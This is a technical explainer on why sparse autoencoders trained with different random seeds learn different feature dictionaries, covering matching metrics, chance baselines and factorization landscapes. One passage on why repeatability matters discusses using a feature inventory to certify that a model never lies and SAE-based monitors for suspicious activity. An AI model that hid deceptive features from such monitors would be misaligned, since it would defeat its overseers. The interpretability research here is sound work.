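# Seed Dependence of Learned Feature Dictionaries and the Reliability of Interpretability Findings

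## Feature dictionaries and what the random seed changes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical role. They use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. The random seed sets the numbers from which SAE training starts, and two runs that differ only in seed can produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that SAEs trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, shared only 30% of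 their features across seeds.

### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Pythia-70m, a small open model common in interpretability experiments, the vector passed from layer to layer has 512 entries, so it is a point in 512-dimensional space. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such vectors as rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to humans.

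Early work tried to interpret the numbers one at a time. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the feedforward block in every layer of a standard language model, each number is the output of one neuron, so this meant assigning a meaning to each neuron, which failed for many of them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron with several unrelated triggers polysemantic.

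The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few features are present at any one token, the small overlaps between their directions do little harm. A single neuron then lies partly along many feature directions and responds to all of them. To undo this packing, researchers look for an overcomplete dictionary, one with more directions than the space has dimensions. They also assume that features add up. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the assumption as

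$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $\phi_i$ is a fixed direction for feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. They treat it as a useful approximation, because experiments have turned up representations that no single direction captures.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a network could keep its features perfectly perpendicular without lining them up with its neurons. Recent work also disputes how polysemantic neurons are. Cammarata now thinks that researchers misread the classic examples. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", he estimates that roughly 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026)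 found that most neurons in a related Qwen model have a single or dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what makes it fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found MLP neurons to be as sparse a feature basis as SAEs.

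If these results hold up, researchers can study MLP neurons without a second model, so the SAE's seed no longer matters there. The problem remains elsewhere, such as in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. As Barez and colleagues explain, the residual stream has no operation that singles out individual coordinates. Its meaningful directions could therefore point anywhere, and some method has to find them.

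### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the SAE and its loss as

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec},$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(z).$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ and bias $b_{enc}$ turn the activation vector into one score per latent. The sparsity function $\sigma$ sets most scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero score by its column of $W_{dec}$, then adds the results and a bias to give the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to reduce the squared reconstruction error over many tokens, plus an optional penalty on latent activity with weight $\alpha$.

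A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its encoder row and decoder column. The decoder columns together form the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose use "feature" only for the concept that a latent may represent, a distinction that much of the literature blurs. The distinction matters here because two runs never share a latent, though their latents may represent the same feature.

Take a space of two dimensions and a dictionary of four directions, each of length 1:

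$$d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=(0,1),\quad d_3=(0.6,0.8),\quad d_4=(-0.8,0.6).$$

In this example, the encoder rows equal the decoder columns, which is a common initialization, and the biases are zero. The sparsity step keeps only the largest score, and the input is the activation vector $h=(2,3)$.

- The encoder takes the dot product of $h$ with each row and gets the scores 2, 3, 3.6 and 0.2.
- The sparsity step keeps the third and zeroes the rest, so $z=(0,0,3.6,0)$.
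- The decoder computes $3.6\times(0.6,0.8)=(2.16,2.88)$.
- The reconstruction loss is $(2-2.16)^2+(3-2.88)^2=0.04$, against a squared length of 13 for the original vector.

One active latent reconstructs nearly all of the vector. Two active latents can reconstruct it exactly, and in more than one way, since $2d_1+3d_2$ and $3.6d_3+0.2d_4$ both equal $(2,3)$. Two dictionaries with no direction in common can therefore reconstruct this vector equally well. More data narrows the choice of dictionary, since a dictionary has to reconstruct every vector from few latents, but how far the choice narrows is a hard mathematical question.

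Real SAEs are much larger. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) uses a dictionary of 8,192 directions for Pythia-70m's 512-dimensional activations. Older dictionary-learning methods searched for the best $z$ separately for each vector, which is too slow for language models. An SAE's encoder computes $z$ in one pass.

The main variants differ in the sparsity step. A ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero and adds an L1 penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent activations. This penalty also shrinks the activations that remain positive. If only the third latent is active in the example and $\lambda=0.4$, the loss is lowest when its value is 3.4, not 3.6. SAE builders usually hold decoder columns at length 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making activations smaller and columns longer, with no gain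 in sparsity.

A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest scores for each input and needs no L1 penalty; the example above used $k=1$. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ activations per input across a batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and passes scores above it unchanged, so a threshold of 3.2 on every latent would give the same $z$ as in the example. Transcoders use this architecture to predict a component's output from its input, while crosscoders encode several layers or models into one shared set of latents. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) treats all of these as versions of a single optimisation problem.

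### Common faults and automated scores

Some latents stop firing altogether. These dead latents waste capacity, and Barez and colleagues say they can make up 10 to 50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE. Lim and colleagues counter this with an auxiliary loss that trains inactive latents on a separate reconstruction task, so that they keep being updated.

Feature splitting happens when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a small SAE. A latent that fires on "bank" in every sense may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Feature absorption happens when a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words that start with S fails to fire on "short" because a separate latent for "short" fires instead. The general latent then looks like a clean detector but misses some cases. Both faults make a dictionary's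 contents depend on choices such as its size, even when the seed is fixed.

Labeling tens of thousands of latents by hand is impractical, so researchers have language models do it. In Paulo and Belrose's procedure, a model sees 40 examples of text on which a latent fires and writes a short explanation. For the detection score, a model then uses only this explanation to pick out which of 200 text sequences activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing scores about 0.5. The fuzzing score uses a similar test on individual highlighted tokens. These automated interpretability scores measure how well an explanation predicts when one latent in one dictionary fires, not whether another training run would find the same latent.

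### Where training can end up

Training starts from some setting of the weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the loss. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface, as in a bowl. Every local minimum of a convex loss, a point that no small change improves, is also a global minimum, where the loss is lowest. The starting point therefore can't cause training to get stuck at a local minimum with a higher loss than the global minimum.

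The SAE loss is nonconvex, and the smallest possible case already shows why. Suppose that the activation is the single number 1, with one encoder weight $e$, one decoder weight $w$ and no sparsity step. The loss is

$$L(e,w)=(1-we)^2.$$

The loss is zero at $e=w=1$ and at $e=w=-1$, but 1 at the midpoint, $e=w=0$. A convex function can't rise between two minima, so the loss is not convex in the two weights together. With either weight fixed, it is a parabola or a flat line in the other. Tang and colleagues proved a similar property for a simplified version of the full-size loss: as long as the same features activate the same latents, it is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and in the encoder when the decoder is fixed.

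The halfway point is also a saddle point. The slope there is zero, but raising both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.98, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount increases it to 1.02. Saddle points tend to slow training rather than stop it, because a small random nudge is usually enough to restart the descent. This two-weight loss function has no bad local minima, since every local minimum satisfies $we=1$ and has zero loss.

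Adding a ReLU changes that. The output becomes $w\max(0,e)$, and a run that starts at $e=-0.5$ has a dead latent, one that never fires. Its loss is 1, and no small change to either weight lowers it, even though a lower loss exists elsewhere. Such a point is called a spurious local minimum. With the same data and loss function, a run that starts at $e=w=0.5$ converges to zero loss.

### What the seed controls

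The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Its main effect is to set the initial encoder and decoder weights. Depending on the training code, it may also set the order in which the SAE sees its data, and a comparison that changes both can't separate their effects. Paulo and Belrose changed only the initial weights, training their SAEs on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues did the same and also kept the hyperparameters (settings such as $k$ and the learning rate) fixed. They note that a shared data order probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, so overlap figures from this design may be somewhat too high.

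Both SAEs train on activations from the same frozen language model, so any disagreement between them comes from the SAE training. Differences in numbering don't count as disagreement, because shuffling an SAE's latents, along with their encoder rows and decoder columns, leaves its function unchanged. Latent 12 in one run therefore has no particular connection to latent 12 in another.

Training two SAEs from the same seed can inflate the agreement between their features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Other researchers had used that collection to match features between adjacent layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depended on the shared starting point.

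### Why repeatability matters

How much a change in the dictionary between seeds matters depends on what the dictionary is for. One goal is a complete inventory of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose quote the hope, from 2022, that researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and the further hope that such a list could support a guarantee that a model will never lie. That guarantee would depend on searching the list and finding no feature for deceiving the user. If a second run finds interpretable features that the first one lacked, the first list was incomplete, and not finding a deception feature in it proves little. The inventory also assumes that the network has one correct decomposition.

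The more modest goal is a decomposition that is useful for some task, such as flagging suspicious activity or suggesting an experiment. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features fit this goal better. Such a dictionary can be one of many, and its users can test it directly on the task. Major laboratories have moved in the same direction, for broader reasons than seed dependence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which historically aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components, now puts more weight on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

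A monitor built on one SAE can work well whether or not a second run would reproduce its latents. But a researcher who says that one of those latents is the model's own concept of deception is making a claim about the network, and retraining the SAE with a different seed is a fair test of that claim.

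## How to tell whether two training runs found the same features

Retraining an SAE can test a claim about a feature only if there is a rule for deciding whether the feature reappeared. The rule must not depend on the order of the latents, which is arbitrary, or on their scale, which can be. In a ReLU SAE, doubling a latent's encoder row and bias while halving its decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This is a second reason to hold decoder columns at length 1.

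Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore treat two decoder matrices $A$ and $A'$ as equivalent if

$$A' = APD.$$

The permutation matrix $P$ reorders the columns, and the diagonal matrix $D$ multiplies each column by a nonzero number. That number can be negative, so a direction and its opposite count as the same feature. Real dictionaries never satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers measure how close they come. Most measures start from cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after scaling each to length 1. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites.

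### From cosines to a score

The simplest method matches each latent in the first run to its nearest neighbour in the second, which is the latent with the highest cosine similarity to it. The average of these similarities is called the mean maximum cosine similarity. The matching is many-to-one because several latents in the first run can share the same neighbour.

One-to-one matching gives every latent a different partner and looks for the pairing with the highest total cosine. Trying every pairing is hopeless, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a time that grows with the cube of the dictionary size. For dictionaries of 65,536 latents, Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor. Their score is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with $F$ latents each, it is

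$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A')=\frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\frac{|\langle a_i,\,a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_{\pi(i)}\|},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The absolute value makes opposite directions match. With more than two runs, they average the score over all pairs of runs.

Paulo and Belrose count shared features instead of averaging, and they use a stricter rule. They compute one Hungarian matching from the decoder columns and another from the encoder rows. A feature is shared if both matchings pair the same two latents and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. Checking both matters because a latent's encoder row and decoder column can diverge during training.

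A small example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Two runs each produce three latents in a three-dimensional space, with these decoder columns:

$$a_1=(1,0,0),\quad a_2=(0.8,0.6,0),\quad a_3=(0,0,1),$$
$$b_1=(0,0,1),\quad b_2=(0.96,0.28,0),\quad b_3=(0,1,0).$$

The cosines between them are:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 0.936 | 0.6 |
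| $a_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

- Comparing latents by number gives cosines of 0, 0.936 and 0, for an average of 0.31.
- The mean maximum cosine is $(0.96+0.936+1)/3=0.97$. Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ have $b_2$ as their nearest neighbour.
- The Hungarian algorithm gives $b_2$ to $a_1$ and leaves $a_2$ with $b_3$. PW-MCC is $(0.96+0.6+1)/3=0.85$.
- At a threshold of 0.7, all three features of the first run have a match under the nearest-neighbour rule, but only two do under one-to-one matching.
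- For the strict rule, suppose that every encoder row equals its decoder column except that of $b_1$, which is $(0,0.8,0.6)$. The encoder matching gives the same pairs, but the encoder cosine of $a_3$ and $b_1$ is only 0.6. One feature in three is shared.

The mean maximum cosine also depends on which run comes first. It is 0.85 when starting from the second run. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the two directions for this reason and reports the average next to the strict count.

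*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses another measure, the number of pairs in the largest one-to-one matching where every pair reaches a chosen cosine. This number can be higher than the count from a Hungarian matching, which maximises the total cosine. For example, if two features from each run can be paired with cosines of either 1 and 0.45 or 0.7 and 0.7, the Hungarian algorithm picks the first pairing because its total is 1.45 rather than 1.4. Only one of those pairs reaches a threshold of 0.7, while both pairs in the second pairing do.

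In real dictionaries, one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching mostly agree. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the features matched by at least one method were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose found that switching methods left the fraction of latents they counted as shared essentially unchanged. Most latents had the same cosine similarity to their match under both methods, and the exceptions were latents whose nearest neighbour was matched to a different latent in the one-to-one matching.

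### Reappearance across many runs

A comparison of two runs gives each feature a yes or a no. To get a finer measure, Gerasimov and colleagues estimate a reappearance probability, the chance that a feature has a match in an independently seeded run. They pick one run as the anchor and compare it with $N$ others:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(k)}\right)\ge\theta\right\}.$$

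Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the anchor run, $e_j^{(k)}$ is direction $j$ in run $k$, and $\theta$ is the threshold, normally 0.7. The term in braces contributes 1 if the feature has a match in run $k$ and 0 otherwise. The rule is many-to-one, so it needs much less compute than running the Hungarian algorithm for every pair.

Their main experiment uses 96 SAEs, so each anchor feature has 95 chances to reappear. They call a feature stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 (91 or more matches) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (4 or fewer). Few research groups have the compute for 96 runs. Lim and colleagues mostly used three, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.7 passes that test 49% of the time, so labels from three runs are noisy for features with intermediate probabilities.

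### What chance alone produces

A cosine of 0.3 between best matches could mean weak agreement or none, depending on the typical cosine between unrelated directions. To find that typical value, take a fixed unit vector $u$ and a random unit vector $v$ in $d$ dimensions, and choose axes so that $u$ lies along the first. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of $v$'s $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages $1/d$. A typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, or 0.036 in 768 dimensions. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) proves that the angles between random vectors cluster around 90 degrees and follow a bell curve as the dimension grows.

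For a bell curve of this width, the probability that a cosine exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $F$ random directions, the expected number above $t$ is $F$ times that. The best match lies near the value of $t$ at which this number falls to 1:

$$F e^{-dt^2/2}=1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}.$$

With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, $t$ is about 0.16. This slightly overestimates the average best match, which is nearer 0.14, because the formula omits smaller terms. Using absolute cosines adds less than 0.01. Liu derived a more exact version in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, and its predictions fall within 0.03% of measured values in 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

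The same raw score can therefore mean different things in different spaces. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, with 128-dimensional activations, Liu found a mean maximum cosine of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the chance level. With 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, 0.73 would be about five times chance. Calibration can also show that runs do not agree at all. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes training runs in which reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline.

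The baseline has to use the same measure as the score. One-to-one matching gives lower values than nearest-neighbour matching, even for random directions, because each latent can be matched only once. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs trained on networks that solve differential equations, computes its baseline by applying the same Hungarian matching to two random dictionaries of the same size.

Random directions spread evenly over the space, but learned ones often form clusters. Lim and colleagues controlled for this by randomly rotating one of the two real dictionaries, which preserves every cosine within that dictionary but destroys its correspondence with the other. No rotated pair reached 0.7. Neither baseline accounts for directions from two runs falling in the same part of the space simply because most of the activations lie there. Ruling that out requires controls that preserve the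 distribution of the data.

### Thresholds and averages

In 768 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine above 0.7 less than once in $10^{81}$ tries, so matches at that threshold are not due to random alignment. Random alignment is much more likely in small spaces. One synthetic experiment by Song and colleagues has 16 features in 8 dimensions, where a random direction has about a 44% chance of having an absolute cosine above 0.7 with at least one of 16 others.

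With a threshold of 0.7, two directions can also count as a match when they are just over 45 degrees apart. A direction halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.707 with each. If one run learns the two features separately and the other learns only their blend, the nearest-neighbour rule counts both features as recovered.

The 0.7 threshold has some empirical support. According to EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and Belrose's study, it excludes more than 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree. Paulo and Belrose also found that matched cosines formed a high cluster and a low cluster, which a threshold between them can separate.

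Matched features with higher cosine similarity also tend to have more similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model explain both features in a matched pair, then rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.28 for pairs with cosines above 0.58, and 4.12 for pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58.

Changing the threshold affects the share of features counted as stable more than it affects comparisons between SAEs. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the stable share fell for every type of SAE, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Lim and colleagues replaced 0.7 with a threshold set at the 95th percentile of a random baseline. In their least stable setting, TopK with $k=256$, the share of features matched rose from at most 4.4% to as much as 15%, still far below the 66% or more at smaller $k$.

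Duplicate latents can inflate the similarity score between two runs. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained dictionaries of 12,288 latents on activations from CLIP, an image model, with and without a penalty on near-copies. Without the penalty, the mean matched cosine was higher (0.85 against 0.78), but 5,564 latents were duplicates, compared with one when the penalty was used. The higher score dropped once they removed the duplicates. One-to-one matching doesn't prevent this inflation, because if both runs contain many copies of a direction, the algorithm can match those copies to each other.

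Dead latents usually lower the score. At $k=256$, 69.3% of the latents in Lim and colleagues' SAEs never fired, and leaving them out raised the stable share from 3.4% to about 16%. However, attempts to revive dead latents can create false agreement. Liu found that resampling them (resetting their weights during training) briefly raised the mean maximum cosine to 0.888, but it later fell below that of runs without resampling. Papers also define dead latents differently. Choi and colleagues use a firing rate below one in a million, while *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* excludes any latent whose encoder row and decoder column have a cosine of 0.1 or less.

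Two runs can have a high average similarity but agree poorly on rare features. Song and colleagues sorted about 16,000 matched pairs by how often they fired. The most frequent group had a mean cosine of 0.964, and the rarest, with 127 pairs, had 0.514. If those 127 cosines had all been zero, the overall average of 0.83 would have dropped by 0.004. Anyone studying a rare behaviour needs the score for the relevant frequency range or for the feature itself.

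### Comparing activations and effects

Two latents can have nearly the same decoder direction and still fire on different inputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the extreme case, where the direction is right but the encoder never activates the latent when the feature is present. A forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, reports a similar failure between separately trained language models, where decoder cosines were about 0.9 but the encoders didn't transfer.

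The direct check is to run both SAEs on the same text and correlate the activations of matched latents. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between stable features and their best matches at $k=64$ and $k=128$. The median for second-best matches was at most 0.03, so the cosine rule identified the right matches in their SAEs.

Comparing decoder directions and comparing activations can rank architectures in opposite orders. Choi and colleagues tested MP-SAE on CLIP. This architecture selects latents one at a time, each to explain the part of the activation that remains. Its matched decoder directions had a mean cosine of 0.694, but the activations had a correlation of only 0.276. An ordinary TopK SAE had a lower cosine, 0.558, and a higher correlation, 0.499. The names of the measures are easy to confuse because Choi and colleagues use "MCC" for the correlation between activations,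 whereas PW-MCC compares decoder directions.

Activations can also determine which latents are paired. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, matched latents by activation correlation because different models don't share a coordinate system. Choi and colleagues recorded each latent's average activation on 50,000 images and ran the Hungarian algorithm on those profiles. The scores shifted somewhat, but the seven methods kept the same ranking, except that second and third place swapped on decoder cosine.

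Correlation can overstate how well latents match the underlying features when those features tend to occur together. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) analyses a case with three true factors. One latent recovers the first factor exactly, while the other two each respond to an equal mix of the second and third. If those two factors are uncorrelated, the average correlation between latents and factors is 0.80. If their correlation is 0.8, the average rises to 0.97, even though the latents mix them just as much.

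Even latents that fire together may affect the language model differently. Testing this requires an intervention such as ablation, which means setting a latent to zero and measuring what changes downstream. Two latents match functionally if ablating either one has the same effect. Gerasimov and colleagues mention a benchmark that evaluates matching methods this way, along with substitution tests, which replace one run's feature with its match from another run. Ablating a latent can also affect features other than the intended one. In a toy model with known features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* divides an ablation's effect on the intended feature by its effect on the others. A ratio near 1 indicates only general damage.

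Interventions also depend on a direction's sign, which PW-MCC discards. The first version of that study's steering code treated every matched direction as pointing the same way as the true feature, so it would have pushed the model away from the intended feature for any match with a cosine near −1.

Functional tests take more computation than comparing weights, and they may show less agreement between runs. In *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, longer training improved decoder agreement, but agreement in activations and effects lagged behind.

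## Factorization problems without bad local minima

Two runs can end with different dictionaries because one got stuck at a higher loss, or because several dictionaries share the same lowest loss. For some nonconvex problems, mathematicians have ruled out the first cause by proving that every local minimum is a global minimum. The loss is then said to have a benign landscape. Many of these problems are factorizations, in which the model is a product of two unknown matrices. An SAE without biases or a sparsity step would also be a factorization.

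### One column, then two

The smallest factorization is the two-weight loss that introduced nonconvexity earlier, now written as

$$f(u,v)=(uv-1)^2.$$

The partial derivatives of $(uv-1)^2$, $2(uv-1)v$ and $2(uv-1)u$, are both zero only at the origin, which is a saddle point, and on the curve $uv=1$, where every point is a global minimum.

The starting point still determines where on the curve a run ends. If the steps are very small, $u^2$ and $v^2$ change at the same rate, so $u^2-v^2$ stays constant. A run from $(0.5,0.5)$ ends at $(1,1)$, while a run from $(2,0)$ ends near $(2.06,0.49)$. A run reaches the saddle only if it starts with exactly $u=-v$, which has zero probability for a random start.

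These endpoints differ only in scale and sign, which measures such as PW-MCC ignore. With two or more columns the differences can be more serious. Let $U$ and $V$ have two columns each, and let the loss depend only on the product $UV^T$. For any invertible $2\times2$ matrix $\Gamma$,

$$(U\Gamma)(V\Gamma^{-T})^T=U\Gamma\Gamma^{-1}V^T=UV^T,$$

where $\Gamma^{-T}$ is the transpose of the inverse. Multiplying $U$ by $\Gamma$ and $V$ by the matching inverse therefore leaves the loss unchanged.

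Suppose that one run ends with $U=V=I$, so its columns are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Another run ends with both factors equal to the rotation

$$\Gamma=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose one run learns a factor with columns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and another learns a factor with columns $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(-0.8,0.6)$. In both runs the product of the factors is the identity matrix, so the loss is the same on any data. The best one-to-one matching of their columns has an average absolute cosine of only 0.8, and a rotation by 45 degrees would lower it to 0.71. Fixing the columns at length 1 doesn't rule out these alternative solutions, because a rotation preserves length.

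*From Symmetry to Geometry* (Zhang, Qu and Wright, 2020), a survey of tractable nonconvex problems, treats this freedom as a symmetry of the loss. Adding a penalty that keeps $U$ and $V$ at similar scales removes the stretching and shearing but leaves the rotations and reflections. With one column, only the two points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ remain, but with two or more there is still a continuous family of solutions.

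### Linear autoencoders

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, described the full loss landscape of a linear autoencoder, a network with no nonlinearity that is trained to reconstruct its $n$ inputs after passing them through $p\le n$ hidden units. Their main theorem assumes that the data's covariance matrix is invertible and has distinct eigenvalues $\lambda_1>\dots>\lambda_n$. The eigenvectors are the principal components of the data, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.

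At every critical point where both weight matrices have full rank, the decoder $A$ and encoder $B$ have the form

$$A=U_{\mathcal I}C,\qquad B=C^{-1}U_{\mathcal I}^T.$$

The columns of $U_{\mathcal I}$ are $p$ of the eigenvectors, and $C$ is any invertible $p\times p$ matrix. The loss is the sum of the eigenvalues left out. With eigenvalues 5, 3 and 1 and two hidden units, the loss is 1 if the third component is left out, 3 if the second is, and 5 if the first is. The last two choices are saddle points, because turning a hidden direction toward the missing stronger component lowers the loss. Critical points with lower rank are also saddles, so every local minimum keeps the top $p$ components.

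The theorem does not limit how long gradient descent takes. Baldi and Hornik noted that it could stall at a saddle, but thought this unlikely in practice. In a follow-up paper, Baldi pointed out that saddles with lower loss are harder to escape because fewer directions lead down from them. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) extended the result to linear networks of any depth and width. Networks with more than three layers can also have flatter saddles, where no direction has negative curvature, so the usual methods for escaping saddles may not work.

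The matrix $C$ has no effect on the loss. Baldi and Hornik expected it to look rather random after training, and thought this was why earlier simulations had not revealed the link to principal components. The hidden units in those simulations seemed to contribute equally, whereas with $C=I$ each unit would have corresponded to one component.

### Matrix completion

Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix, such as a table of users' ratings in a recommender system. Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, studied the symmetric case. The unknown $d\times d$ matrix is $M=ZZ^T$, where $Z$ has $r$ columns, and training looks for an $X$ such that $XX^T$ fits the observed entries. They make three assumptions:

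- Each entry is visible independently with probability at least some polynomial in $r$, $\log d$ and the two constants below, divided by $d$.
- No row of $Z$ is much larger than average, with a constant $\mu$ setting the limit. If all of $M$'s nonzero entries sat in one small block, a random sample would probably miss them.
- The ratio $\kappa$ of the largest to the smallest singular value of $Z$ is bounded.

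They also add a penalty on large rows of $X$. Under these conditions, every local minimum satisfies $XX^T=M$. Stochastic gradient descent from any starting point reaches such a solution in polynomial time with high probability. Ordinary gradient descent from a random start converges to one with probability 1.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see when $r=1$ and every entry is observed. Let $M=zz^T$ with $\|z\|=1$, and let $x$ be a local minimum of $\tfrac12\|zz^T-xx^T\|^2$.

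- The gradient at $x$ is zero. Taking its dot product with $x$ gives $\langle x,z\rangle^2=\|x\|^4$.
- The curvature at $x$ in the direction of $z$ can't be negative, which gives $\|x\|^2+2\langle x,z\rangle^2\ge1$. Since $\langle x,z\rangle^2\le\|x\|^2$, it follows that $\|x\|^2\ge1/3$. Then $\langle x,z\rangle$ can't be zero.
- Taking the dot product of the gradient with $z$ gives $\langle x,z\rangle(1-\|x\|^2)=0$, so $\|x\|=1$. The first step then gives $\langle x,z\rangle^2=1$, which means that $x=\pm z$.

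Each step uses only sums over the matrix's entries. A large enough random sample approximates those sums, so the argument still holds, with small errors, when most entries are missing.

### Equal loss without equal factors

In both problems, a benign landscape guarantees that successful runs reach the same loss, but not that they find the same factors. Ge and colleagues note that $ZR$ is as good a solution as $Z$ for any rotation $R$, and they aim only to find one of these equivalent solutions. This doesn't affect a recommender system's predictions, which depend only on the product of the factors. But an interpretability researcher who wants to know what the third column of $Z$ represents would get a different answer with each seed.

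Suppose two linear autoencoders compress 768-dimensional activations into 64 hidden units, and their decoders have perpendicular unit columns and differ by a random rotation. Their reconstructions are identical, but within the shared 64-dimensional subspace their columns are as unrelated as random directions. The approximate formula for chance matches, $\sqrt{2\ln F/d}$, gives a best match for each column of about 0.36 in 64 dimensions, but only 0.10 for 64 random directions in the full space. The two runs would therefore score about 3.5 times the chance level for the full space, even though they agree only on the subspace.

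### How sparsity rules out rotations

A sparsity penalty can break the tie between rotated solutions. Take data points at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and compare the two dictionaries from the rank-two example. Both reconstruct the data exactly. The first needs one coefficient of 1 for each point, but the rotated dictionary needs two:

$$(1,0)=0.6\,(0.6,0.8)-0.8\,(-0.8,0.6).$$

The sum of absolute coefficients rises from 1 to 1.4. For a rotation by angle $\phi$, the sum is $|\cos\phi|+|\sin\phi|$, which equals 1 only at multiples of 90 degrees. Those rotations only swap the columns or flip their signs. If the columns must stay perpendicular and have length 1, the continuous family shrinks to eight solutions, since there are two orders and four choices of sign. For $d$ columns there are $2^d\,d!$ solutions, a huge but finite number, and all of them contain the same features.

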